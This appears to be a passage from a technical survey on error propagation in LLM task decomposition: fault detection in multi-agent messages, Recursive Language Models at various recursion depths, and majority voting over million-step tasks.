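| Part of it was missing | 76.2% |
| Its content had changed | 26.3% |
| It was an old message | 10.0% |
| It arrived too late or not at all | 0% |

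An incomplete message is harder to detect than a missing one, because a missing message stops the work, while the next agent usually accepts an incomplete message as normal. A run can also succeed even when agents fail to detect a fault. In one follow-up test, every run with faults succeeded because good evidence also arrived by another route, yet in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence.

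*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar split when it altered the replies agents got from software tools. Across five setups, agents passed an average of about nine in ten tests when the tool failed to run properly, but just under half when it ran and returned poor data.

Models have trouble noticing omissions even when given the source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models that check AI-written medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They made pairs of notes that differed by one fact and recorded how often the model gave the flawed note the lower score, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight versions of the checker, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when a fact was added or altered, and 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

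Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several checks didn't solve the problem. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the best version caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised a false alarm on 6.2% of good ones. A merge in a summary tree can't use this method because it doesn't have the source to list facts from.

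People may be better at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. Ought's judges did badly with missing evidence, but they didn't have medical training or the full text.

One remedy is to mark omissions. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models detected deleted text much better when a placeholder showed where it had been. They also found omissions harder to detect when there were fewer of them, which suggests that a single clue missing from a merge would be hard to notice. In the nine-chunk mystery, it might help if L2 noted that it had left out some minor events at the dinner party, so that a later task had a reason to ask about them. This would work only in a system that lets later tasks ask questions.

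### Conflicts and uncertainty

When sub-answers conflict, the final step at least has a sign that something is wrong. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) gives examples of a model using this sign well. In one, three agents tried to find out what a character says in a video. One couldn't get the transcript, one found the quotation through a web search, and one answered from memory. The combining model compared how each had reached its answer and used the one from the search. In other examples, it judged the evidence conflicting or incomplete and looked for more, but failed to confirm the answer.

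In *IterSynth*, the agent sometimes accepted a source that looked authoritative but was wrong, and then misread correct evidence that it found later. Wang and colleagues report that agents detected a problem in only a third of their 95 failed runs and never removed the error.

A model is more likely to correct an error if it can redo the work. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) altered steps in partial solutions to math problems. Some models labeled the altered number a typo and recalculated it. Another flagged the solution as suspect and reviewed it without stating what the error was. Leaving out steps lowered DeepSeek v3.2's accuracy only from 98% to 97%. These models had access to the whole problem, as in the list tasks where a merge could repair a failed subproblem.

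When a sub-question can't be answered, marking it as unresolved does less harm than guessing. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complex rumors from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had models label each one true, false or unverified. Wrong "true" or "false" labels led to more errors in the final verdict than cautious "unverified" labels. Splitting helped only when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. Repeating all the evidence after every claim often made the verdicts worse.

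Many systems have no good way to show that a subtask's answer is uncertain. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an agent may be weighing several possible answers when the next step needs a single one. The agent therefore passes on its best guess, which the next step can't distinguish from a well-supported answer. The paper's argument is conceptual, and experiments on vague or uncertain sub-answers are still much rarer than experiments on wrong ones.

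### How far the evidence supports a ranking

The planted faults support a rough order for how easily a system notices a bad sub-answer. A missing sub-answer is the easiest to notice, one with altered content is harder, and one that looks complete but omits something is the hardest. In the experiments with agents and with medical notes, altered content was easier to notice than omissions, and Ought's judges also had trouble with missing evidence.

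It is unclear where conflicting and vague sub-answers belong in this order, because researchers have mostly reported examples or shares of errors rather than success rates. The place of incoherent sub-answers is also unclear, although labelers in the book experiment agreed less when judging incoherent summaries.

Ranking the faults by how much harm they do gives a different order, and it changes with the task. The next table shows how often agents failed in the layout where the final decision also received an unaltered copy of the evidence by another route.

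| Task | Failed when the content had changed | Failed when part was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Online forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| Office work | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Software repair | 3.1% | 100.0% |

Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. In some tasks, a correct answer counted as a failure if it lacked the required evidence. Zhou and colleagues describe a forum task where a run with the right answer failed because three pieces of evidence were missing. The 100% figures may therefore overstate how often missing evidence led to a wrong answer.

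Errors that arise naturally are even harder to interpret. In *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (2026), when one step of a research task failed, the next step also failed in 91% to 100% of cases. These rates are weak evidence of propagation because the models' average scores were no higher than about 12% on any step, so most steps would probably have failed anyway.

Systems can recover from altered or incomplete evidence if they can get a fresh copy. In a smaller test on forum tasks, Zhou and colleagues added a check that looked up the evidence again whenever something seemed wrong. Success rose from 44.4% to 77.8% with incomplete evidence and from 33.3% to 77.8% with altered evidence, matching the rate in runs without faults. Forwarding the corrupted message again only repeated the error.

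## Recursive Language Models at recursion depths 0 to 3

The forum agents that Zhou and colleagues tested did better when they could look up the evidence again. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that keeps the whole source available throughout. A recursive language model (RLM) is an ordinary language model working in a Python session that holds the input. The May 2026 version of the paper includes one of the few direct comparisons of different recursion depths.

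### The input as a variable

The procedure is a loop:

```
store the input in a Python session as the variable "context"
give the root model the question and the length of the input
repeat:
    the root model writes code
    the session runs it; the code can search or slice "context",
        call a model on any slice, and save the answers
    the root model receives a shortened printout
until the root model names its final answer
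```

The root model receives the user's question. It doesn't have to read the whole input, so the input can be far longer than its context window. It can write code that cuts the input into pieces and sends each piece to a model in a separate call, or sub-call. A loop of a few lines can make thousands of sub-calls. The code stores the answers in variables, and they enter the root model's context only if the code prints them.

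In one run, GPT-5 had to find the name of a beauty pageant winner at a town festival in 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. The question described the festival only by clues, such as a vegetable stew with fish. GPT-5 first searched the documents for likely words and found a promising article. It sent the article to a sub-call, which returned a name, and then used two more sub-calls to check the name. The answer was right, and the run cost about 8 cents.

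The root model of an RLM can return to any passage, unlike the final task in plain hierarchical merging. In the nine-chunk mystery, it could learn from chunk 8 that a key mattered, search the book for "key" and find the gardener in chunk 2. It can therefore recover a detail that every sub-answer left out, but only if something prompts it to search. Code can also do some of the merging. Once sub-calls have sorted thousands of questions into categories, a program can count each category without error.

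### Recursion depth and tree depth

At a maximum recursion depth of 0, the root model can write code but can't make sub-calls. At 1, its code can call a plain model, which answers in text. At 2, a sub-call can start another RLM with its own Python session and sub-calls, and a maximum of 3 allows one more level.

Recursion depth is different from tree depth, because an RLM can build a tall tree or a long chain without any sub-call starting another. Even with a maximum recursion depth of 1, the code can summarize every section of a document in separate sub-calls and then send all the summaries to another sub-call to be combined. Zhang and colleagues' instructions to the model include an example of this. Another example goes through a book section by section and passes along what it has found so far, much like incremental updating.

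The model may also stop short of the maximum depth. When the maximum is 2 or 3, the instructions provide one function for a plain model call and another for a full RLM, and recommend the second for subtasks complex enough to need splitting or several steps. The runs that go past the first level may therefore be those with harder problems.

Deeper levels also lose some of the root's advantage. A sub-call that receives chunks 1 to 3 can reread them repeatedly, but it can't read chunk 8. If the root divides the source badly, sub-calls again lack context they need.

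### Results for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder

Zhang and colleagues tested all four depths on four tasks:

- CodeQA: multiple-choice questions about collections of program code, with 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens.
- BrowseComp-Plus: research questions that require facts from several of 1,000 documents, with 6 to 11 million tokens.
- OOLONG: a list of general-knowledge questions, with 131,000 tokens in total. The model has to work out the category of nearly every question, for example to decide which of two categories is more common.
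- OOLONG-Pairs: a similar list with 32,000 tokens. The model has to name every pair of users whose questions meet certain conditions.

The scores are percentages. For OOLONG-Pairs they are F1 scores, which penalize both missing and wrong pairs.

| Model and task | Direct baseline | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
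| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

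On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, most of the improvement over the direct baseline appears at depth 0. There are no sub-calls at that depth, so the improvement comes from access to the source through code. Part of the gap also reflects the context window, which was too small for some CodeQA inputs and all BrowseComp-Plus inputs. Sub-calls matter more on OOLONG, where a program can't reliably tell what kind of question a line contains. Without sub-calls, GPT-5 did worse there than in a single pass.

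Zhang and colleagues also tested a method close to incremental updating, in which a model summarizes what it has read whenever its context fills up. With GPT-5 writing the final answer, the method scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus and 46.0 on OOLONG, well below an RLM at depth 1. It scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, because almost any entry in the list might be needed and a summary has to drop most of them. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries, but using GPT-5 for them instead gave similar results on 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

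Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-5's scores at depths 0 to 3 are 56, 67, 70 and 71, and Qwen3-Coder's are 43, 43, 42 and 41. Neither average shows the steep decline that a compounding-loss model would predict if each extra level added a fixed risk of error. However, the experiment varied only the maximum depth allowed, while a compounding-loss model describes the levels a system actually uses.

Judging by average costs, GPT-5 appears to have used the deeper levels sparingly. On OOLONG-Pairs, a run cost $0.33 with a maximum depth of 1 or 2 and $0.39 with a maximum of 3. On BrowseComp-Plus, the cost fell from $0.99 with a maximum depth of 1 to $0.55 with 2 and $0.51 with 3. Cost is an imperfect measure of how much the deeper levels were used, because the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls in all the GPT-5 runs. This also means that at depth 2 a weaker model wrote the code inside the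 sub-calls. Qwen3-Coder handled its own sub-calls.

GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rises steadily with depth, perhaps partly because the task magnifies small improvements in the sub-answers. Suppose 100 users meet a condition, which makes 4,950 pairs. A system that finds only 90 of the users can list at most 4,005 of those pairs, even if its program forms pairs perfectly. Missing 10% of the users therefore loses about 19% of the pairs. If a sub-call that can write code sorts its questions more carefully, an extra level can raise the score even though it adds another place for errors. In the noise framework of Xu and colleagues, the drop in model noise would outweigh the rise in aggregator noise.

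### Differences that could be chance

OOLONG has 50 questions, BrowseComp-Plus has 150 and OOLONG-Pairs has 20. The CodeQA scores are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 questions. With 50 questions, the standard error is about 7 points for a score near 50%, and about 10 points for the difference between two such scores if their errors are independent. The uncertainty in the difference may be smaller because every depth used the same questions, but calculating it would require the results for each question.

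GPT-5's CodeQA score rises by four questions to a peak at depth 2 and then falls by four, which is no evidence that depth 2 is best. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 gains 18 points from depth 1 to depth 3, but with 20 queries, the standard error of that difference could be as large as 15 points. The score rises at every depth, which makes a real effect more likely, but confirming it would take a larger test.

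Qwen3-Coder's score fell 22 points on CodeQA between depths 0 and 3, and 22 points on OOLONG between depths 1 and 2. Each drop is a little over two standard errors. That would be fairly good evidence in a planned comparison, but it is weaker here because these are the two largest drops in a table with many possible comparisons. The increase on BrowseComp-Plus from 44.7 to 68.0 is about four standard errors because the sample is larger. This increase is therefore the best-supported effect of going past depth 1, and it occurred with the model that did worse on average at greater depths.

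A sample of 20 can be misleading. In a separate test, GPT-5 scored 100% with sub-calls and 90% without them on 20 of the 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, but the gap was only 3.3 points on all 150.

### Errors in code and unused answers

Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's lower average at greater depths to syntax errors, mistakes that prevent code from running. In the depth-1 runs, Qwen3-Coder made these errors much more often than GPT-5, even when it reached the right answer. Only the root writes code at depth 1, but sub-calls can also write it at depth 2, so they can fail in the same way and pass the failure up to the root.

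If this is right, the extra level did harm by adding a kind of task that the model was bad at. Models have become much better at programming since GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder came out in 2025, so syntax errors should matter less now. The explanation is incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues counted the errors only at depth 1, and errors in sub-calls can't explain why the BrowseComp-Plus score rose so much at depth 2.

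Qwen3-Coder also had trouble returning answers it already had. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, it sent nearly 800 questions to sub-calls in batches of 100, collected the categories and used code to build the list of pairs, which was stored in a variable by the end of the first step. The model then checked the list several times, tried to return it in a form that the program didn't accept, and repeated the whole process five times with new sub-calls. When the program prompted it for a final answer, it wrote one itself instead of returning the stored list, and that answer was wrong.

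This kind of mistake was common. To train a smaller model, Zhang and colleagues collected Qwen3-Coder's runs on another set of tasks. Qwen3-Coder misused the command for giving a final answer in 16% of turns and the command for returning a variable in 13%. A program corrected these mistakes before training, which made the smaller model much better.

The two models also split tasks very differently. Qwen3-Coder sometimes made hundreds or thousands of sub-calls for a simple task where GPT-5 made about ten. The researchers had to add a warning to Qwen3-Coder's instructions telling it to put more text into each call.

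### Hints about how to split a problem

How a model first splits a task affects whether it succeeds. On OOLONG, Zhang and colleagues changed the worked examples in GPT-5's instructions. Examples of RLM runs led to better first splits and much better scores, even when the examples were unrelated to the task. GPT-5 often recovered from a bad first split, but a good one still helped. The instructions for depths 2 and 3 also contain an additional function and an example of how to use it, so some of the change between depths 1 and 2 in the depth table could come from the new instructions.

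The tests of more detailed hints used LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made up of many subproblems that depend on each other. All the RLM runs used GPT-5.2 with a maximum recursion depth of 1.

| Method | Overall | Math | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct baseline | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Direct baseline with similar hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
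| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The hints instruct the root model to leave all the reasoning to sub-calls. One sub-call first lists the subproblems and their dependencies. The root then sends out every subproblem whose inputs are ready, copies the verified answers word for word into the next round, and builds the final answer from the stored results. The root must check each answer before it is used elsewhere, either by getting an independent second answer or by testing whether the value is plausible.

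Without the hints, the RLM did far worse than a single pass on math and computer science, so a model that can make sub-calls won't necessarily use them well. With the hints, it could work through many layers of dependent subproblems at recursion depth 1, because the root managed every layer itself and kept the answers in a dictionary.

The hints combine advice on splitting tasks with checks on the answers, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The checks are a form of the repair described earlier and may be especially useful in problems where one wrong value makes everything that depends on it wrong.

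### A smaller test with DeepSeek and Kimi

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested depths 1 and 2 with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One task was OOLONG, with inputs of 1,024 to 65,536 tokens. The other was S-NIAH, in which the model must find one phrase or number hidden in unrelated text.

| Model and task | Direct baseline | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
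| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink", but each figure comes from a single run of 20 questions. Chance could easily explain the drops between depths 1 and 2, which are three questions for DeepSeek on S-NIAH and one for Kimi on OOLONG. The larger drops from the direct baseline are harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek found every hidden item in a single pass but missed six of 20 at depth 2, and Kimi lost more than 26 points on OOLONG at depth 1. When a model can already read the whole text well, working through code and sub-calls seems to add more errors than it prevents.

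According to Wang's notes, DeepSeek found the answers when run directly on OOLONG but scored 0 because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Its rise to 42.1 with the RLM is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. The direct run's true accuracy is unknown, so the RLM could have been better or worse.

Wang describes three types of failure in the logs. In the first, the model answered from its training instead of the text. At depth 2, DeepSeek had to find a "special magic number" in a document, but it listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. This may have happened because a sub-call received the question without the right passage.

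In the second type, the model returned Python code instead of the answer. Wang's example comes from Kimi at depth 1, so this failure doesn't require deep recursion. All of Kimi's RLM runs had also failed at first because the program couldn't handle the markers around the model's reasoning, so Wang removed them.

In the third, the model kept checking and explaining. On one OOLONG question at depth 2, DeepSeek spent more than 12 minutes writing out each step and then didn't give its answer in the required form. DeepSeek's average time on S-NIAH rose from 3.6 seconds in a single pass to 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2.

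Most of these failures, like Qwen3-Coder's, are errors in running the procedure or returning the result, unlike the gradual loss of facts in summary trees. Stricter formats and better stopping rules could reduce these errors, but they would not recover a clue that a chapter summary left out.

### Fixed and unlimited depth in theory

Yang and colleagues proved that the number of recursion levels affects which problems a model can solve at all when it calls itself and each call returns only an answer. They compared methods that limit each context to about S tokens, where S is at least the input length.

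| Method | Problems it can solve |
| --- | --- |
| One context, nothing removed | Those that take about S steps, and at most roughly S² |
| One context with summarization | Those that need about S units of memory |
| Recursion with a fixed number of levels | The same as summarization |
| Recursion with unlimited levels | Those that take up to exponentially many steps in S |

Shallow recursion is limited because it adds little memory. With three levels, the active context and the two suspended ones hold at most 3S tokens in total. This is the same order of memory as a single context, so a summarizer with a slightly larger context could do the same work. With unlimited levels, the stack of suspended contexts can grow exponentially, although the model still reads only S tokens at a time. Reaching the method's full power may take exponentially many levels.

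In this theorem, 2 and 3 are both fixed numbers, so moving from one to the other adds no power. Yet at depth 1, GPT-5 scored 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs, while the summarizing agent scored 0.1. These scores don't contradict the theorem, which is about what an ideal model could do with unlimited steps. An ideal summarizer could solve OOLONG-Pairs by rereading the list and keeping careful notes. The theorem also counts everything that a call stores. For an RLM, this includes the variables in the Python session, which can hold far more than the model's context window, so a summarizer would need an equally large memory to match it.

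The theorem also assumes error-free steps. At an error rate of one in a million per step, a computation with a million dependent steps and no repair would succeed 37% of the time, and an exponentially long computation would almost certainly fail.

Yang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, by trying one assumption at a time in nested calls. It was right on 98% of easy problems and 95% of medium ones. On hard problems, which had more conditions than any in its training, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without this training, scored 88% on easy problems, 65% on medium ones and 51% on hard ones.

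In a second experiment, small models learned to search for a forced win in Go on a 4×4 board and were tested on whether they reproduced the whole search correctly.

| Method | Searches like those in training | Longer searches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All reasoning in one context | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| One context, finished reasoning erased | 71.0% | 5.6% |
| Recursive calls | 91.8% | 38.5% |

Recursion helped a great deal, but accuracy still fell by more than half on longer searches. Because every step had to be right, the every-node formula predicts some of this decline even if the error rate per step stays the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes could build up as recursion gets deeper, as they can in one long text. When a subtask returns only its answer, any faulty reasoning stays out of other subtasks, but a wrong answer still reaches the task above.

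### Fixed operations in place of the model's code

If code written by the model causes many of the failures, removing it should help. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026) removed it in λ-RLM, a system described in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*. The model chooses the type of task from a menu. A program then splits the input, sends the pieces to the model and combines the results with tested operations such as filtering, counting and pairing. The model does the final combining for only a few types of task.

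Roy and colleagues compared this system with an ordinary RLM on nine models and four tasks. The new system scored higher in 29 of the 36 comparisons, including all 12 with the weakest models, 11 of 12 with the middle group and six of 12 with the strongest. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 13.8 to 35.7, but Llama 3.1 405B's rose only from 55.3 to 57.9. On CodeQA, Llama 3.1 405B did better when it wrote its own code (62.1 against 55.7), probably because it could adapt its approach to each collection of code. The larger gains for weaker models support the view that weak programming is a large part of the problem with RLMs, though the new system also supplied ready-made strategies for each type of task.

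The paper also gives a formula for how accuracy falls with depth. If a is the accuracy of a leaf task, m the accuracy of merging at one level, L the number of leaf tasks and d the tree depth, then in the worst case:

```
P(correct) = a^L * m^d
```

Roy and colleagues conclude from this that accuracy falls only as a power of the input's length, more slowly than in a single pass, but that doesn't follow. The number of leaf tasks, L, grows in proportion to the input's length, so the chance that all of them are right, a^L, shrinks exponentially. With 1,024 leaf tasks at 99% accuracy, it is about 0.00003. Their power law replaces L with the number of levels, which for splits into two gives 0.99^10, or about 90%. That is close to the formula for the survival of one fact, not the chance that every leaf task is right. Their formula also counts only one merge per level, although this tree has 1,023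 merges. They separately describe the case where each question depends on a single leaf and merging is perfect, in which accuracy stays constant however long the input is.

The experiments are less informative about depth than the formula. In one test with Qwen3-8B on OOLONG, choosing the number of pieces per split at random, between 2 and 100, lowered the score from 48.3 to 31.5. But this changed the depth of the tree, the width of the merges and the size of the pieces at the same time. The published procedure splits an input only when it doesn't fit in the model's context window. Several of the models had windows as long as the longest test inputs, except for some inputs in CodeQA, so it is unclear how many runs built a deep tree.

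In another test, the model merged the results instead of a program, and the score fell from 48.3 to 43.6. Mistakes in merging could explain the drop, but so could chance, since the test had only 50 questions. The time per question rose more clearly, from 62 to 108 seconds.

### A chain of fresh starts

Mitra and Ulukus (2026), in *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning*, use several root models in a row instead of adding levels below one root. Each root starts with a new context and receives the original question and source, a short summary, a page of working notes and any files that earlier roots wrote, such as a list of events found in a transcript. It can correct and extend these files, then either answer or hand the work to the next root.

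This resembles incremental updating, except that every step has access to the source. A later root can check a doubtful entry against the original text, so the repair rate could be much higher than in a chain of summaries.

With GPT-5-mini, the method did better than a single run of the same model with tools on all four tests:

| Test | Single run | Chain | Average number of roots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
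| RULER | 87% | 92% | 1.8 |
| BABILong | 44% | 59% | 2.7 |
| LongBench v2 | 41% | 52% | 2.4 |
| OOLONG-real | 14% | 38% | 3.4 |

The gain was largest where the chains were longest, but the system decides when to stop, so it probably used more roots on harder tasks. The chains also cost about two and a half times as much on average. Mitra and Ulukus didn't include an ordinary RLM in the comparison, so the improvement could come from the sub-calls and extra computation, and the handoffs between roots may have contributed little.

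They also warn that a later root with access to the source may not use it well. If the first root defines an event wrongly, later roots may keep that definition and carefully correct the entries in a list built on it. A later root can also ignore a good list and start again from something worse.

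## Long chains of small steps with voting

At an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of getting a million steps in a row right is effectively zero. Yet in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to complete 1,048,575 dependent steps without a mistake in the result. Individual calls to the model still produced errors, but the system had the model answer each step several times and kept the answer that won a vote.

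### One move per call

The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take just over a million. According to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, the company whose lab led the work, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution alone had failed completely beyond about eight disks.

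Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. The prompt gave the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk to the next peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it where it was. The model returned a move and the new position, and the next call started from that position with no record of earlier reasoning.

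A program discarded any response that was badly formatted or reached 750 tokens without finishing, and queried the model again. It counted each remaining response as a vote until one answer had three more votes than any other.

To choose a model, the team measured error rates on a sample of steps. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors, and GPT-4.1 nano cost the least per token. But GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models, by thousands of dollars. The open-weight GPT-OSS 20B would have been cheaper still, at 5 cents per million input tokens and 20 cents per million output tokens, but the team found OpenAI's service more reliable. The full run needed at least 3.1 million calls.

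GPT-4.1 mini's shorter responses were wrong on roughly one step in a thousand. The error rate per step barely changed as the number of disks increased, so the constant rate used in simple compounding models was realistic here.

### Why a small margin is enough

Suppose each call gives the right answer with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because different wrong answers would split the wrong votes. Voting stops when one answer leads by k votes.

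If the right answer wins, it has n + k votes and the wrong answer has n, for some n. Any particular order of those votes has probability p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins instead, with probability p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever n is. Every sequence in which the right answer wins has a mirror image of this kind, so the overall odds are the same:

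```
P(right) / P(wrong) = (p / (1 - p))^k

P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 - p) / p)^k)
```

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the chance of a wrong decision at a given step is about (1/99)^4, or one in 96 million. The chance of at least one wrong decision over the puzzle's million steps is about 1%, compared with 66% for k = 3. Each extra vote in the margin makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a task a thousand times longer needs a margin only one or two votes larger.

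The next table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle, with a target of at least a 95% chance of a perfect run.

| Accuracy per call | Margin needed | Average votes per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

Voting lowers accuracy when each call is right less than half the time. If a call is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right decision to 23%.

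The every-node formula still holds for the whole chain, but voting makes e, the error rate per task, tiny. In principle, voting could also work for a task tree. At a 1% error rate per call, voting with a margin of two would raise the chance of an error-free result in the earlier 223-task tree from 11% to 98%, using just over two calls per task on average.

The program has to hold a vote on each small step, not on the finished work. At 99% accuracy per step, a call that carries out 100 steps gets them all right 37% of the time, and one that carries out 1,000 steps almost never does. Few answers to such long tasks would match, so the computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of steps per call.

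### Steps that go wrong repeatedly

The derivation assumes that calls err independently. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps and found no step that was wrong both times. Errors are so rare that independent ones would almost never coincide in a sample of that size, so the test rules out strong correlation but not the existence of a few steps that the model often gets wrong.

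Some errors in the full run were correlated. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. The number was much higher when the researchers counted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of response removed many of these double errors. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and circular.

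Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong answers, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top, and moved disk 13 to that peg. Those answers passed the format check, which tested only that all 20 disks were present. But some added disk 13 to one end of the list and some to the other, which split the wrong votes between two different answers.

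*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle where errors of this kind make the method fail. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of n pieces on a single row have to swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the million-step experiment, the prompt included the strategy. The model got most moves right almost every time, but for some values of n it got a few wrong more than half the time, and voting on those moves settles on the wrong answer.

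The researchers' own method, LEAD, first asks the model for the next move several times. If the answers differ, the model predicts eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it, and the program uses a vote on what those predictions imply to choose the current move. Predicting ahead can expose a mistake, because a bad move may soon lead to a position that makes no sense. The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle.

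| Model and puzzle size | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, n = 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, n = 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, n = 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, one model completed a million moves of one puzzle, but voting failed within 200 moves on another. GPT-5.2 with voting solved a 288-move puzzle nearly every time but never solved a 255-move one, so the number of steps mattered less than whether any step was consistently hard.

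*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a similar voting system, recommends splitting such a step further or giving it to a stronger model. But a single move in Checkers Jumping is already about as small as a step can be, and LEAD works by giving the model a larger piece of the problem. Different models tend to fail on different moves, though, so votes from several models might help.

### Short contexts and past mistakes

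With one call per move, the model's context also contains none of its earlier errors except those that survive in the current position. Self-conditioning, the tendency of models to make more mistakes after their own mistakes, is therefore unlikely to develop. Sinha and colleagues tested this remedy on their running totals by showing the model only its most recent turns. The shorter the history, the longer the model went without error. This works for a running total because the next step needs only the latest value.

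Asking models to check their own earlier answers worked less well. Gemma 3 models did better at first but soon filled their context windows with the checking, and Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

Voting also gave Gemma 3 12B only a small improvement, less than it got from using the same number of tokens to reason step by step. This may differ from the million-step result because here the model gave its answers without working them out. The votes in each set also shared the same conversation history, including its earlier mistakes, so their errors were probably far from independent.

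Reasoning can make a single call very reliable. Without voting, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one response with at least 80% accuracy. If errors were independent, that accuracy would correspond to about one mistake per 10,000 steps.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, looked at how accuracy falls when a model does a long repetitive task in one response. They report that a constant error rate per output token fits the data poorly. In their account, the model pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant tokens, and these small errors add up over the text. The model writes a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the task's length c and two fitted numbers. The first, r, is a noise rate, and the second, q, is roughly the number of ways the answer can plausibly go wrong:

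```
accuracy = gamma(q/2, q / (2 * r * c^2)) / Gamma(q/2)

with q = 2:   accuracy = 1 - exp(-1 / (r * c^2))
```

The lower-case gamma is the incomplete gamma function, which reduces to the second line when q = 2. The next table uses r = 0.0001 and compares the result with a constant error rate chosen to match it at length 100.

| Length | Two-parameter model | Constant error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
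| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,600 | 0.4% | 0.07% |

Accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then drops quickly as tasks get longer. For very long tasks, it falls as a power of task length, which is slower than exponential decay, but by then the model nearly always fails.

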